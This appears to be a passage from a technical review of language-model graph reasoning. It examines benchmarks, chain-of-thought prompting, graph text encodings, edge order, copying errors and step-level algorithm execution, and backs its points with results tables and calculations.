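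The networks were large enough for the task. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can handle graphs in which connected nodes are up to $3^L$ edges apart. For two layers that is nine edges, the length of a ten-node chain. The problem was the training data. On pairs too far apart for the network to link, a rule based on degree still lowered the training error, so training strengthened that rule. When the researchers trained only on graphs within the limit, the networks learned the real algorithm. A network that answers in one pass can thus easily pick up the degree shortcut, though this doesn't show that text-davinci-003 did.

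### Majority baselines

The majority baseline is the score a model would get by always giving the more common answer. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the questions have the answer "yes", and a model says "yes" with probability $q$ whatever the graph looks like. Its expected accuracy is

$$A = \pi q + (1-\pi)(1-q)$$

For NLGraph's balanced connectivity and cycle tasks ($\pi = 0.5$), $A$ is 50% for every $q$. For GraphQA's cycle check ($\pi = 0.82$), $A$ rises from 18% to 82% as $q$ goes from 0 to 1, so any prompt change that affects $q$ also changes the score.

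Fatemi and colleagues also report scores by type of graph, which show how much of this happened. A complete graph, with an edge between every two nodes, always contains a cycle, while a path graph (a single line of nodes) and a star (one centre joined to all the other nodes) never do. The table gives PaLM 62B's accuracy and the share of "yes" answers that this accuracy implies.

| Graph type | Contains a cycle | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, CoT | "Yes", zero-shot | "Yes", CoT |
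|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | always | 91.7 | 69.3 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Star | never | 8.1 | 21.3 | 91.9 | 78.7 |
| Path | never | 5.9 | 19.7 | 94.1 | 80.3 |

Given only the question, PaLM answered "yes" 92 to 94% of the time whether or not the graph had a cycle, so it was not detecting cycles. CoT more than tripled its accuracy on path graphs, but only because the model answered "yes" less often on every type of graph. It still answered "yes" more often on paths and stars than on complete graphs. Fatemi and colleagues attribute the gain to examples with and without cycles, which weakened the model's strong prior that graphs have cycles.

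The edge-existence task has the same problem. The correct answer is "no" for 54% of its questions, so always answering "no" would be more accurate than PaLM with its best prompt, which scored 44.5%. CoT raised accuracy from 19.8% to 39.6% on complete graphs and lowered it from 60.9% to 42.0% on path graphs. The two changes nearly cancel out, as they would if CoT had only made PaLM answer "yes" more often.

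### How far ahead a solver must look

Balancing the answers prevents a model from scoring above chance by always giving the most common answer, but a balanced question can still be too shallow to need much search. Distance from start to goal can be a misleading measure of depth. A long chain has only one outgoing edge at each step, so the model never has to choose between paths.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) therefore measures difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to know the correct next node after the start. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, spell out the procedure:

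1. Collect the nodes that the start's edges lead to, label each with its own name, and set the lookahead $L$ to 1.
2. If the goal is among the collected nodes, stop.
3. If one label appears on all of the collected nodes, stop, because any route to the goal must begin with the node of that name.
4. Otherwise, replace the collected nodes with the unvisited nodes that their edges lead to, pass the labels on, add 1 to $L$ and return to step 2.

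In the seven-node graph, A is the start and G is the goal. Round 1 collects B and E, each labelled with its own name. Round 2 collects C, labelled B, and F, labelled E. Round 3 collects D and G, so the search stops with a lookahead of 3.

Without the edges B→C and C→D, round 2 would collect only F. F is labeled E, so the search would stop there with a lookahead of 2, even though G is still three edges from A. If the graph were the chain A→E→F→G, round 1 would collect only E and the lookahead would be 1, the same as for a chain of a thousand edges.

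Lookahead can never exceed the distance to the goal, which makes it possible to estimate how deep NLGraph's problems are. The average distance between two nodes in a random graph with $N$ nodes and edge probability $p$ is approximately

$$\frac{\ln N - 0.577}{\ln (pN)} + \frac{1}{2}$$

NLGraph's hard connectivity problems have 26 to 35 nodes and an edge probability of 0.3 or 0.7. The average is largest for the fewest nodes and the lower probability:

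$$\frac{\ln 26 - 0.577}{\ln 7.8} + 0.5 = \frac{2.681}{2.054} + 0.5 \approx 1.805$$

So the average lookahead of the hard set is at most about 1.8. A direct count is consistent with this. In such a graph, 30% of pairs of nodes share an edge, about another 63% share a neighbour, and the remaining 7% or so are three or more edges apart.

The estimate treats each problem as one plain random graph, which isn't quite right. In one medium problem that Wang and colleagues print, twelve nodes share 45 edges and the other two connect only to each other. A plain random graph that dense would almost never leave a pair of nodes cut off from the rest, so the generator probably built graphs from separate blocks. If a 26-node graph consisted of two blocks of 13, the formula would give a distance of about 1.96 edges within each block. Either way, the typical connected pair is about two edges apart.

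At that depth a solver needs to do little more than check for a shared neighbour, so a chain of thought has no long search to write out. The chain set is an exception, because its questions run from one end of a chain to the other. Like NLGraph's, other simple generators produce mostly shallow problems. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports that random directed graphs made without special care usually have a lookahead of 1 or 2. To discourage shortcuts, it constructs graphs with a chosen lookahead and spreads the training problems evenly over the range of lookaheads.

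Even where the lookahead is larger, writing out steps does not guarantee a search, because the model may choose its first step by a shortcut. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) tests this on graph problems with two candidate answers. Because of how its graphs are generated, the correct candidate tends to have fewer incoming edges than the wrong one, and the correct first node on the path tends to have fewer incoming and more outgoing edges than the alternatives. Reversing such clues without changing the correct answer showed which ones each model used. Models trained to answer directly relied on the candidates' incoming edges. The chain-of-thought model used the degrees of the nodes next to the start, both to choose which one to follow and to predict the answer. Its written path could therefore look like the result of a search even when the model had used those degrees to choose the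 first node, which was the only hard decision.

### Requiring the whole path

A grader can rule out many lucky answers by requiring the path as well as the "yes". Dai, Wen and colleagues (2024) measured how much difference this makes in *Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*. For each graph size, their undirected problems included 50 pairs of nodes at each distance from one to five edges, 200 pairs in separate components, and 50 pairs in which one node had no edges. They scored each "yes" twice, once on the answer alone and once counting it only if the accompanying path existed.

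On the largest graphs, written as edge lists, GPT-4 correctly said that a path existed for 90% of the pairs of nodes five edges apart, but gave a valid path for only 58%. Llama 3 managed 94% and 42%. For pairs one or two edges apart, GPT-4's scores were closer, at 100% and 86%. Dai and colleagues found that most problems in earlier benchmarks fell in that range, so those benchmarks could hide the gap.

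GPT-4 was right about only 34% of the node pairs in separate components, and wrongly answered that a path existed for about two-thirds of them. This makes its 90% accuracy on distant pairs look much less like the result of search. When one node had no edges, however, GPT-4 was right 92% of the time. Such a node never appears in the edge list, so the model could answer correctly just by detecting that it was missing.

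Tang and colleagues apply the same principle to all ten GraphArena tasks, and they grade invalid ("hallucinatory") answers separately from valid but "suboptimal" ones. On the large graphs for the four polynomial-time tasks, 43.5% of GPT-4o's answers were correct, 15.4% suboptimal and 37.3% hallucinatory. Grading answers only as right or wrong would combine the last two groups, although they call for different explanations.

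The "suboptimal" grade means more on some tasks than on others. A valid but overlong route between two distant nodes takes several correct steps. In the maximum-clique task, any two nodes that share an edge form a valid clique, so a model could earn the grade by reading a single edge.

Requiring a full path doesn't completely rule out guessing, since a random choice between B and E in the seven-node graph leads to the complete path half the time. With $B$ branches of this kind, the chance is $1/B$. When Rameshkumar and colleagues asked models only for the next step in problems with large lookahead, accuracy settled near this rate, at about one half with two branches and one quarter with four.

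The stricter grading makes newer results on old benchmarks more convincing. On NLGraph's hard connectivity problems, GPT-4o gave a full valid path 75% of the time, close to the 77% that text-davinci-003 scored with CoT when it only had to answer yes or no. Two reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, reached 96% and 99%, which leaves almost no room to measure gains from any method on these problems.

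### Whether training on graph problems carries over

A model that has learned to search should still be able to search when the problem looks different. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?*, tested this with NLGift, a benchmark of 37,000 problems. They trained GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-2-7B on problems with step-by-step solutions, usually 500 at a time. They then tested the models on problems that differed from the training problems in one respect: wording, range of numbers, graph structure, task, or setting, which changed from artificial graphs to questions about the real world.

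They used two standards. A model shows "significant transfer" if training on one pattern improves its score on another, compared with the untrained model, by more than chance would explain ($p < 0.01$). "Strong recovery" requires it to regain at least 80% of what training directly on the test pattern would have gained:

$$\frac{A_{\text{other pattern}} - A_{\text{untrained}}}{A_{\text{same pattern}} - A_{\text{untrained}}} \geq 0.8$$

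GPT-3.5-turbo correctly sorted 4.4% of large graphs in topological order before training, 46.6% after training on small graphs and 75.2% after training on large ones. Training on small graphs therefore produced about 0.6 of the gain from training on large ones (42.2/70.8), which is a large improvement but falls short of strong recovery. Llama-2-7B, trained on small graphs, correctly sorted 88.4% of small graphs but 2.2% of large ones.

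Models coped best with changes of wording, numbers and structure, showing significant transfer in 75% of these cases and strong recovery in 35%. Even here, Llama-2-7B's learning was tied to surface features. After training on connectivity problems with numbered nodes, it scored 67.2% on the same wording and 66.0% on another wording that used numbers. When the nodes were labeled with letters or people's names, it scored about 51%, no better than before training.

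Training on one graph task transferred much less well to another. Only 8 of 24 combinations showed significant transfer, none showed strong recovery, and training made the model worse in 9. Training on topological sort raised GPT-3.5-turbo's connectivity score from 73.8% to 89.0% but lowered its shortest-path score from 42.0% to 38.0%. On real-world questions, such as those that require linking several facts, training on artificial graphs gave significant transfer in 6% of cases and made the model worse in 69%.

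Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are "mostly pattern regurgitators", but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that a few hundred examples of one graph task did not teach these two models, both from 2023, a general method. The tasks also differ in substance, because the shortest-path problems have weighted edges. A model that had learned breadth-first search from connectivity problems would still lack part of what it needed to solve them.

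Later tests with other models support the same conclusion, though. GraphWiz, a version of Llama-2-7B trained specifically on graph problems, solved between 0.2% and 1.2% of GraphArena's small problems. Tang and colleagues attribute this mainly to unfamiliar tasks and a different text format. Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* that existing models trained on graph problems still struggled on a new set of 202 tasks, most of which combine two to four simpler ones.

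## Reading a graph from text

A model can fail on a graph problem before it starts to reason if it loses or misplaces edges while reading the description. Written reasoning steps would then help little, because even a flawless search through the wrong graph can give a wrong answer. If this explains the small gains from chain-of-thought prompting, describing the same graph in a different text format should change scores more than adding steps does.

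### Three encodings of one graph

The seven-node graph has appeared so far as an edge list:

E→F, A→B, F→G, C→D, A→E, B→C

A neighbour list, also called an adjacency list, gives each node its own entry:

A: B, E; B: C; C: D; D: none; E: F; F: G; G: none

An adjacency matrix has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 wherever an edge leads from the row's node to the column's:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
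|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **E** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **F** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **G** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The edge list puts the two ends of each edge side by side, but A's two neighbours are three edges apart, and a model has to check all six edges to be sure of finding both. The neighbour list puts them in one entry, though finding which nodes lead *to* G still takes a scan of every entry. The matrix shows A's neighbours in a row of seven unlabelled digits, so the model has to count positions to work out that the 1s stand for B and E. A matrix also grows with the square of the number of nodes, so 20 nodes need 400 digits however few edges there are.

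Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Serialization*, measured the effect on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, with 100 graphs per task.

| Encoding | Listing a node's neighbours | Counting the edges |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour list | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Sorted edge list | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| Shuffled edge list | 52.1 | 43.1 |
| Matrix | 32.0 | 8.0 |

Models list a node's neighbours more accurately when the encoding requires them to gather less information from across the text. They count edges more accurately from an edge list, probably because a neighbour list of an undirected graph mentions every edge twice. The best encoding therefore depends on which facts the task needs.

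### Encoding compared with steps

GraphQA's "adjacency" encoding is an edge list with numbered nodes, and its "incident" encoding is a neighbour list. When Fatemi and colleagues asked PaLM 62B which nodes a given node connects to, with no examples or reasoning steps, it scored 19.8% with the edge list and 53.8% with the neighbour list. CoT lowered the neighbour-list score to 30.2%. The neighbour list already gives the answer in one line of the prompt, so reasoning steps could add little.

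The neighbour list did not help every model. The smallest PaLM 2 scored 11.2% with it and 17.6% with the edge list, while the larger PaLM 2 S scored 72.2% and 32.8%.

The table below sets the average gain from CoT on PaLM 62B against the range of CoT scores across the nine encodings.

| GraphQA task | CoT minus few-shot, average | Lowest to highest CoT score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge existence | +6.0 | 39.6 to 46.6 | 7.0 |
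| Node degree | +11.8 | 14.6 to 75.0 | 60.4 |
| Node count | +2.3 | 15.2 to 57.6 | 42.4 |
| Edge count | +0.8 | 7.8 to 25.2 | 17.4 |
| Connected nodes | +0.7 | 7.2 to 30.2 | 23.0 |
| Cycle check | +20.6 | 46.2 to 62.6 | 16.4 |

The spread between the best and worst of the nine encodings is larger than the gain on every task but cycle check. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of encoding, because part of the spread is chance. With 500 graphs per score, the best and worst of nine equally good encodings would score six or seven points apart by chance, so the spread on edge existence is no evidence that the encoding matters there. The spreads on node degree and node count are far too large to be explained by chance.

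Finding edges doesn't explain all the differences between encodings. The edge list and the neighbour list produced most of CoT's gain on node degree, and their scores with CoT were only four points apart, so grouping the neighbours helped little. Both number the nodes. The other seven encodings use letters or people's names instead, and in the printed samples they give the same edges in the same order as the edge list. CoT's benefit on this task therefore depended almost entirely on how the nodes were labelled, which doesn't change the graph. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that numbered nodes help because the answer is also a number.

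Fatemi and colleagues also asked PaLM to list the nodes that a given node does *not* connect to. It scored 0.5% with the bare question and close to zero with every other prompt. None of the nine encodings mentions missing edges, so the model has to infer them, whereas a matrix would show them as zeros. But the correct answer is often a long list, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, so the low scores are weak evidence that the model misread the graph.

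### The order of the edges

An edge list can be easier or harder to read depending on its order. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?*, gave GPT-3.5 the same edge lists in random order and in the order in which a search would meet the edges. For the seven-node graph, searching from A, those orders are:

- Breadth-first: A→B, A→E, B→C, E→F, C→D, F→G
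- Depth-first: A→B, B→C, C→D, A→E, E→F, F→G

On cycle detection, breadth-first order raised accuracy from 64.5% to 72.7%, averaged over five kinds of prompt. That is 8.2 points. (The 12.7% improvement that Ge and colleagues highlight is relative to the starting score.) Other tasks gained more. Here are the effects of adding steps and of reordering the edges, each measured from few-shot prompting with random order:

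| Task | Few-shot, random order | Change from adding steps (CoT) | Change from the better search order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 81.1 | +2.9 | +8.2 (breadth-first) |
| Cycle detection | 65.4 | +10.4 | +13.9 (breadth-first) |
| Shortest path | 26.1 | +12.9 | +19.3 (breadth-first) |
| Topological sort | 58.2 | −2.1 | +19.7 (depth-first) |
| Hamilton path | 40.0 | +6.1 | +27.5 (depth-first) |

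Reordering the edges helped more than adding steps on all five tasks. But a search order can also give away part of the answer. The depth-first list above ends with A→E, E→F, F→G, which is the whole answer to the A-to-G question. A Hamilton path is one long walk, and depth-first order lists edges along long walks, so the 27.5-point gain probably reflects a prompt that already contained part of the solution.

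The shortest-path result is better evidence about reading. The search that ordered the edges started at a random node, so the order was not particularly likely to spell out the requested route, but it did keep each node's edges close together. This was also the only task on which CoT clearly helped more once the edges were in order, with its lead over few-shot prompting growing from 12.9 to 22.1 points.

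Even a neighbour list can't put everything side by side. The route from A to G requires the entries for A, E and F, and in a large graph those could be thousands of words apart. Firooz, Sanjabi and colleagues (2024), in *Lost-in-Distance*, asked GPT-4 and two Llama 3 models how many neighbours two nodes had in common. The graphs had 1,000 nodes, with about 100 neighbours each, and the prompt contained only the edges of the two nodes in question. The researchers then moved the shared neighbours to the beginning, middle or end of each node's list. Accuracy fell by as much as a factor of six as the matching entries moved apart, in neighbour lists as well as edge lists. They model the accuracy for two facts at positions $p_1$ and $p_2$ as

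$$F(p_1, p_2) = \gamma \, G(p_1) \, G(p_2) \, H(|p_2 - p_1|)$$

where $G$ is the accuracy of retrieving one fact from a given position, which is lowest in the middle of the prompt, $H$ is the effect of the distance between the facts, and $\gamma$ is a constant. In principle this is something written steps should fix. A model that writes "A leads to B and E; E leads to F" has copied distant facts next to each other. It still has to copy them correctly.

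### Copying a graph without solving anything

Dai and colleagues tested copying alone by asking GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to rewrite graphs from one encoding into another, without answering any questions about them. They used 50 smaller graphs, averaging 11 nodes and 34 edges, and 50 larger ones, averaging 20 nodes and 110 edges. A rewrite counted as correct only if every edge was right.

| Rewrite | GPT-4, smaller | Llama 3, smaller | GPT-4, larger | Llama 3, larger |
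|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour list to neighbour list | 100 | 94 | 100 | 90 |
| Edge list to edge list | 100 | 88 | 92 | 70 |
| Neighbour list to edge list | 94 | 88 | 66 | 74 |
| Edge list to neighbour list | 94 | 74 | 50 | 32 |

The models dropped some edges and added others that were not in the graph, although the task needs no search. The hardest rewrite requires gathering a node's neighbours when they are scattered through the text, which a breadth-first search also has to do.

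All-or-nothing marking makes the errors look more frequent than they are. If a model copies each edge correctly with probability $r$, independently of the others, it gets all $M$ edges right with probability $r^M$. GPT-4's 50% on 110 edges implies

$$r = 0.50^{1/110} \approx 0.994$$

or about one error in 160 edges. On the smaller graphs the same calculation gives about one in 540. So GPT-4 read each edge less reliably in longer descriptions, but it still read almost all of them correctly. Following a known five-edge path at 99.4% per edge would succeed about 97% of the time, so copying errors of this size matter mainly when a model has to go through most of the graph.

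Dai and colleagues' path-finding results are consistent with this. In the largest graphs, replacing edge lists with neighbour lists barely changed how often GPT-4 gave a valid path between nodes one or two edges apart. For nodes five edges apart, it raised GPT-4's score by 18 points to 76% and Llama 3's by 22 points to 64%. Each score is based on 50 problems, so each of those gains is about two standard errors. But neighbour lists did not help GPT-4 with nodes in separate components, so trouble finding edges probably doesn't explain why it claimed paths that don't exist.

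### Build-a-Graph prompting

If reading is the problem, one remedy is to make the model write out the graph before it starts on the question. Wang and colleagues' Build-a-Graph prompting, which tells the model to construct the graph first, was meant to give it a "buffer zone" for taking in the graph. It recovered some of CoT's losses on NLGraph.

On cycle detection, Build-a-Graph improved on plain CoT by 1.3 points on easy graphs, 6.0 on medium and 8.8 on hard ones. The gain may not come from better reading, even though a reading aid should help more on harder graphs, where the lists are longer. Wang and colleagues also tried describing a suitable algorithm instead, without any instruction to construct the graph, and that raised the hard score by 10.8 points. On shortest path, Build-a-Graph added about four points on both easy and hard problems, roughly one standard error in each case.

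Other tests also found little or no benefit. With GPT-3.5 and randomly ordered edges, Ge and colleagues found that adding the sentence to CoT raised accuracy from 75.7% to 76.1% on cycle detection and from 38.9% to 40.7% on shortest path. On GraphQA, adding the sentence lowered PaLM's average on five of the six tasks, including cycle check, where it fell from 58.0% to 52.1%.

The instruction also doesn't specify an encoding for the graph. If the model repeats the edge list, each node's neighbours are still scattered through it. If the model writes a neighbour list instead, it has to do the conversion that GPT-4 got fully right for only half of the larger graphs.

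### Whether reasoning models still have trouble reading

Newer models depend less on how the graph is encoded. Herbst and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on 49 graph tasks, and it scored 88% whether the edge list came as plain text, as JSON (a common data format) or as Python code for the NetworkX library. It did worse only with code for another library, PyG, which puts all the start nodes in one row and all the end nodes in another, so the model has to match positions across the rows to read even a single edge. Models trained specifically on graph problems were the most sensitive to format.

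Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, go further and conclude that performance is largely independent of format. They compared an edge list, a neighbour list, a table and an edge list with numbers in place of real-world names, but tested only one model, Qwen3-32B, on two tasks with at most 50 nodes. On graphs of 8 to 15 nodes, the model scored 100% in every format, so those graphs could not show a difference between formats.

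The larger graphs, with 31 to 50 nodes, do show a difference between formats. The model answered each question eight times and the researchers took the most common answer. When it had to count the nodes within a given distance, it scored 66.7% with the edge list, 76.7% with the table, 83.3% with numbered nodes and 100% with the neighbour list. These scores imply 30 problems per format, so the model failed ten with the edge list and none with the neighbour list, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries. On the other task, finding the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes, the neighbour list did worst, at 3.3%, and no format scored above 26.7%.

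Other work from 2026 also finds that format still matters. *PetriBench* (2026) tests models on Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. For the four models in its format comparison, JSON and an XML format generally gave higher accuracy than a compact edge list, though they made the prompts much longer. *Graph Property Inference in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that neighbour lists usually reduced errors, but only modestly, when models with 3 to 4 billion parameters estimated a graph's numerical properties.

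The remaining trouble is mostly with long inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning models still reproduce parts of the graph incorrectly from memory, and that lengthening the node names without changing the graph lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues, a different team from NLGraph's, separated reading from solving most clearly in their 2026 benchmark of 202 tasks. Their models wrote programs to solve the problems, so a computer carried out the algorithm. The prompt contained either the whole graph or only the location of a file for the program to open.

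| Nodes | Graph in the prompt | Graph in a file | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.0 | 72.7 | −0.3 |
| 100 | | | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | | | 45.6 |
| 10,000 | 11.5 | 43.6 | 32.1 |

The graph's location made no difference at 10 nodes. The gaps at 1,000 and 10,000 nodes overstate the models' reading errors, because graphs that large can exceed many models' input limits. A 100-node graph normally fits, so most of the 18.9-point gap at that size probably comes from models losing edges when they transfer the graph from the prompt to the program.

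## Following an algorithm

A model that has read every edge correctly must still execute each step of an algorithm without error. Sprague and colleagues found that CoT helps mainly with execution, and a graph search is almost entirely execution. The small gains on graph problems are therefore surprising. One explanation is that the models execute the steps badly even when they write them out.

### What one step demands

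In the second round of the search from A to G, the queue holds B and E. The model must get four things right before it can start the third round.

| Demand | In round 2 | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find the right edges | Look up the edges leaving B and E, which are sixth and first in the list | Missing E→F hides the only route to G, while missing B→C does no harm |
| Update the state | Take B and E off the queue, and add C and F to the queue and the visited set | Losing F from the queue loses the route |
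| Choose the next item | Take C and then F, in the order they joined the queue | Taking the newest node first turns the search into depth-first search, which may return a longer path |
| Know when to stop | Go on, because G has not turned up and the queue is not empty | Stopping here gives the answer "no path" |

Written steps help most with updating the queue, because the model can copy the last queue it wrote instead of working it out again. They help less with looking up edges, since the edges are in the same place in the prompt whether or not the model writes anything.

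A prompt can help a model execute an algorithm by naming it, demonstrating it on worked examples, or stating all the steps. Naming the algorithm helps only if the model learned the procedure in training. With worked examples, the model must work out the general rule from a few cases. When the prompt states all the steps, the model only has to follow them, so failures in this case are the clearest evidence that execution is the problem.

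### Naming the algorithm

Wang and colleagues, who built NLGraph, tried something close to naming the algorithm. Their Algorithmic Prompting puts a short description of an algorithm before the worked examples in a CoT prompt. For shortest path, the description begins "We can use a Depth-First Search (DFS) algorithm". They expected text-davinci-003 to do better if the prompt first described the relevant algorithm.

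| NLGraph task | CoT | CoT with algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle detection, easy | 84.7 | 77.3 |
| Cycle detection, medium | 63.3 | 74.0 |
| Cycle detection, hard | 53.3 | 64.0 |
| Cycle detection, average | 66.8 | 71.8 |
| Shortest path, easy | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| Shortest path, hard | 29.5 | 28.0 |
| Hamilton path, average | 24.0 | 22.1 |

The gains on medium and hard cycle problems are three to four standard errors, so they are probably real. But few-shot prompting had already averaged 70.3, so the description, like the Build-a-Graph sentence, did little more than recover the accuracy lost by adding worked steps. The changes on Hamilton path and shortest path are within sampling error.

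On shortest path, Wang and colleagues also replaced the description with a row of dots, one for each character. The model then solved 66.7% of the easy problems and 31.0% of the hard ones, slightly more than with the real description. The difference is less than one standard error, so the results give no sign that the description's content mattered.

The choice of algorithm may be partly to blame. Depth-first search finds a path, but to find the shortest one in a weighted graph it has to follow every path and compare the totals. Dijkstra's algorithm would have been a better choice. Hamilton path has no known fast exact algorithm that a prompt could name.

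### Demonstrating the algorithm

Advocates of CoT usually claim that worked examples teach a model a procedure, which it then applies to new problems. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* using Blocksworld, a standard planning problem that involves moving blocks one at a time to form given stacks. Much of their study uses an especially easy version called table-to-stack, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a stated order. The solver only has to find the bottom block and then add the others in that order.

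They wrote five CoT prompts, listed here from the most general to the most specific:

1. Zero-shot CoT applies to any problem.
2. The progression proof explains what makes a plan correct. Its example gives the state before each action, the reason the action is allowed, and the state afterwards. It applies to any planning problem written in the same formal language.
3. The universal algorithm takes every stack apart and then builds the goal stacks from the table. It applies to all Blocksworld problems.
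4. The stacking prompt demonstrates only table-to-stack problems.
5. The lexicographic prompt demonstrates only table-to-stack problems whose goal is in alphabetical order, such as A, B, C.

The table gives the percentage of 261 table-to-stack problems that each model solved. It leaves out the lexicographic prompt, which covers only some of the problems, and includes two prompts with examples but no steps.

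| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| General Blocksworld examples, no steps | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Progression proof | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Table-to-stack examples, no steps | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Stacking prompt | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

GPT-4 reached 51.3% with the universal algorithm, which works for any Blocksworld problem. This score doesn't support Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that only the most specific prompt came anywhere near GPT-4's jump from 3.8% to 59.3%. Claude 3 Opus scored 12.6 points higher with the universal algorithm than with the stacking prompt, a difference of about three standard errors.

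The two successful prompts both contain a rule for choosing which block to move next. The progression proof sets out the full state after every action but has no such rule. It did no better than examples without steps, and for Claude 3 Opus it did much worse. This suggests that writing down the state is of little use to a model that has no rule for choosing the next item.

Tests on taller stacks of blocks give stronger evidence that CoT prompts don't teach models the procedure. The worked examples had two or three blocks, and the test problems had up to 20. With every prompt, accuracy fell quickly as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. Voting over several chains lowered the scores, while a conventional planning program solved every problem. Stechly and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the procedure should be able to apply it to taller stacks too, so they attribute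 the gains from CoT to pattern matching.

But accuracy would also fall on larger problems if a model had learned the procedure and sometimes made mistakes. Building a stack of $n$ blocks takes $2(n-1)$ actions, because the model has to pick up and place every block except the bottom one. With 95% accuracy per action, a model would finish a stack of three 81% of the time and a stack of 20 only 14% of the time.

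Stechly and colleagues tested this explanation with arithmetic. They asked GPT-4-Turbo to simplify nested expressions such as 3/(9−(5+1)), built so that every intermediate result is a single digit, which leaves only 118 possible operations. Five models, including GPT-4-Turbo, got all 118 right when asked about them one at a time, but GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy with CoT still fell on longer expressions. Stechly and colleagues conclude that accumulating errors are not the cause, at least for these problems, and that the model never learned the algorithm.

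The test covers only part of a step. In a long expression the model also has to find the innermost bracket, copy everything else correctly and detect when nothing is left to simplify. It could make mistakes in any of these even if its arithmetic is perfect, so accumulating errors remain a possible cause.

Two other tasks from the same study give better evidence for pattern matching. In one, the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after a series of people flip it or leave it alone, and in the other it has to give the last letter of each word in a list. Models scored 96.8% and 48.2% when the worked examples contained incorrect reasoning, and 98.9% and 51.1% when the reasoning was correct. If the models were learning the procedure from the examples, incorrect ones should have lowered the scores more.

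The coin task is also the only case where CoT carried over well to longer problems. GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes on problems with up to four people, and its accuracy stayed above 90% until there were 31. The only thing to track is whether the coin is heads or tails. The next item is always the next sentence, and the problem ends where the text ends. Three of the four demands of execution therefore take almost no work.

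### What stacks of blocks can show about graphs

A Blocksworld problem is path-finding, like the robot's errand in the example from Wei and colleagues, with a path from one arrangement of the blocks to another. The graph for ten blocks has about 59 million nodes, one for each arrangement, but the prompt never lists its edges. The model works out the moves from the rules, so Blocksworld can't test whether a model finds the right edge in a jumbled list. Table-to-stack problems don't require search either, because the goal gives the order of the moves. They test whether a model can keep its place and choose the next item, so they are useful evidence about execution but weak evidence about problems in which reading or searching is the harder part.

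Some of Wang and colleagues' results on graphs also support this. On shortest-path problems, accuracy with CoT fell steadily as the number of nodes on the best path grew, although the procedure stayed the same. On cycle detection, text-davinci-003's accuracy fell when the worked examples were larger ones from the medium or hard set instead of the easy set. Larger examples are closer in size to the problem, but they also have more steps for the model to follow and copy.

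### Scoring each step separately

A mistake in one step can spoil all the later ones, so a wrong final answer is little evidence of how hard each step was. Taylor, Cuturrufo and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?*, avoided this problem with a benchmark called MAGMA. It covers breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm, Prim's algorithm and the Floyd-Warshall algorithm. Prim's algorithm finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes, by repeatedly adding the lowest-weight edge that reaches a new node. The Floyd-Warshall algorithm finds the shortest distance between every pair of nodes, allowing one more node as a stopover at each step.

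The prompt gives the algorithm's name and the graph's edges, and the model must give the result of the next step, such as the nodes known to be reachable so far. The conversation already contains the correct results of all earlier steps, so a mistake in step 3 can't affect step 4. The graphs are random, with half of all possible edges.

Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned small models on the intermediate steps of up to 1,000 runs of each algorithm. The table shows how often one of these models, Llama 3 8B Instruct, got an intermediate step exactly right.

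| Algorithm | 5 nodes | 10 nodes | 15 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 93.3 | 74.0 | 38.6 |
| Depth-first search | 74.0 | 70.3 | 77.2 |
| Dijkstra | 61.3 | 42.2 | 58.6 |
| Prim | 63.4 | 48.1 | 54.3 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 64.7 | 52.8 | 30.9 |

Errors cannot accumulate here, yet the accuracy of a single breadth-first step fell by more than half as the graph grew from 5 to 15 nodes. The steps themselves became harder because the list of edges was longer and the answer contained more nodes. The accuracy of depth-first steps stayed about the same at every size.

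In a graph of 15 nodes, the answer to one Floyd-Warshall step can contain 105 distances, and one error makes the whole step wrong. If errors are independent, getting all 105 right 30.9% of the time implies about 98.9% accuracy on each distance.

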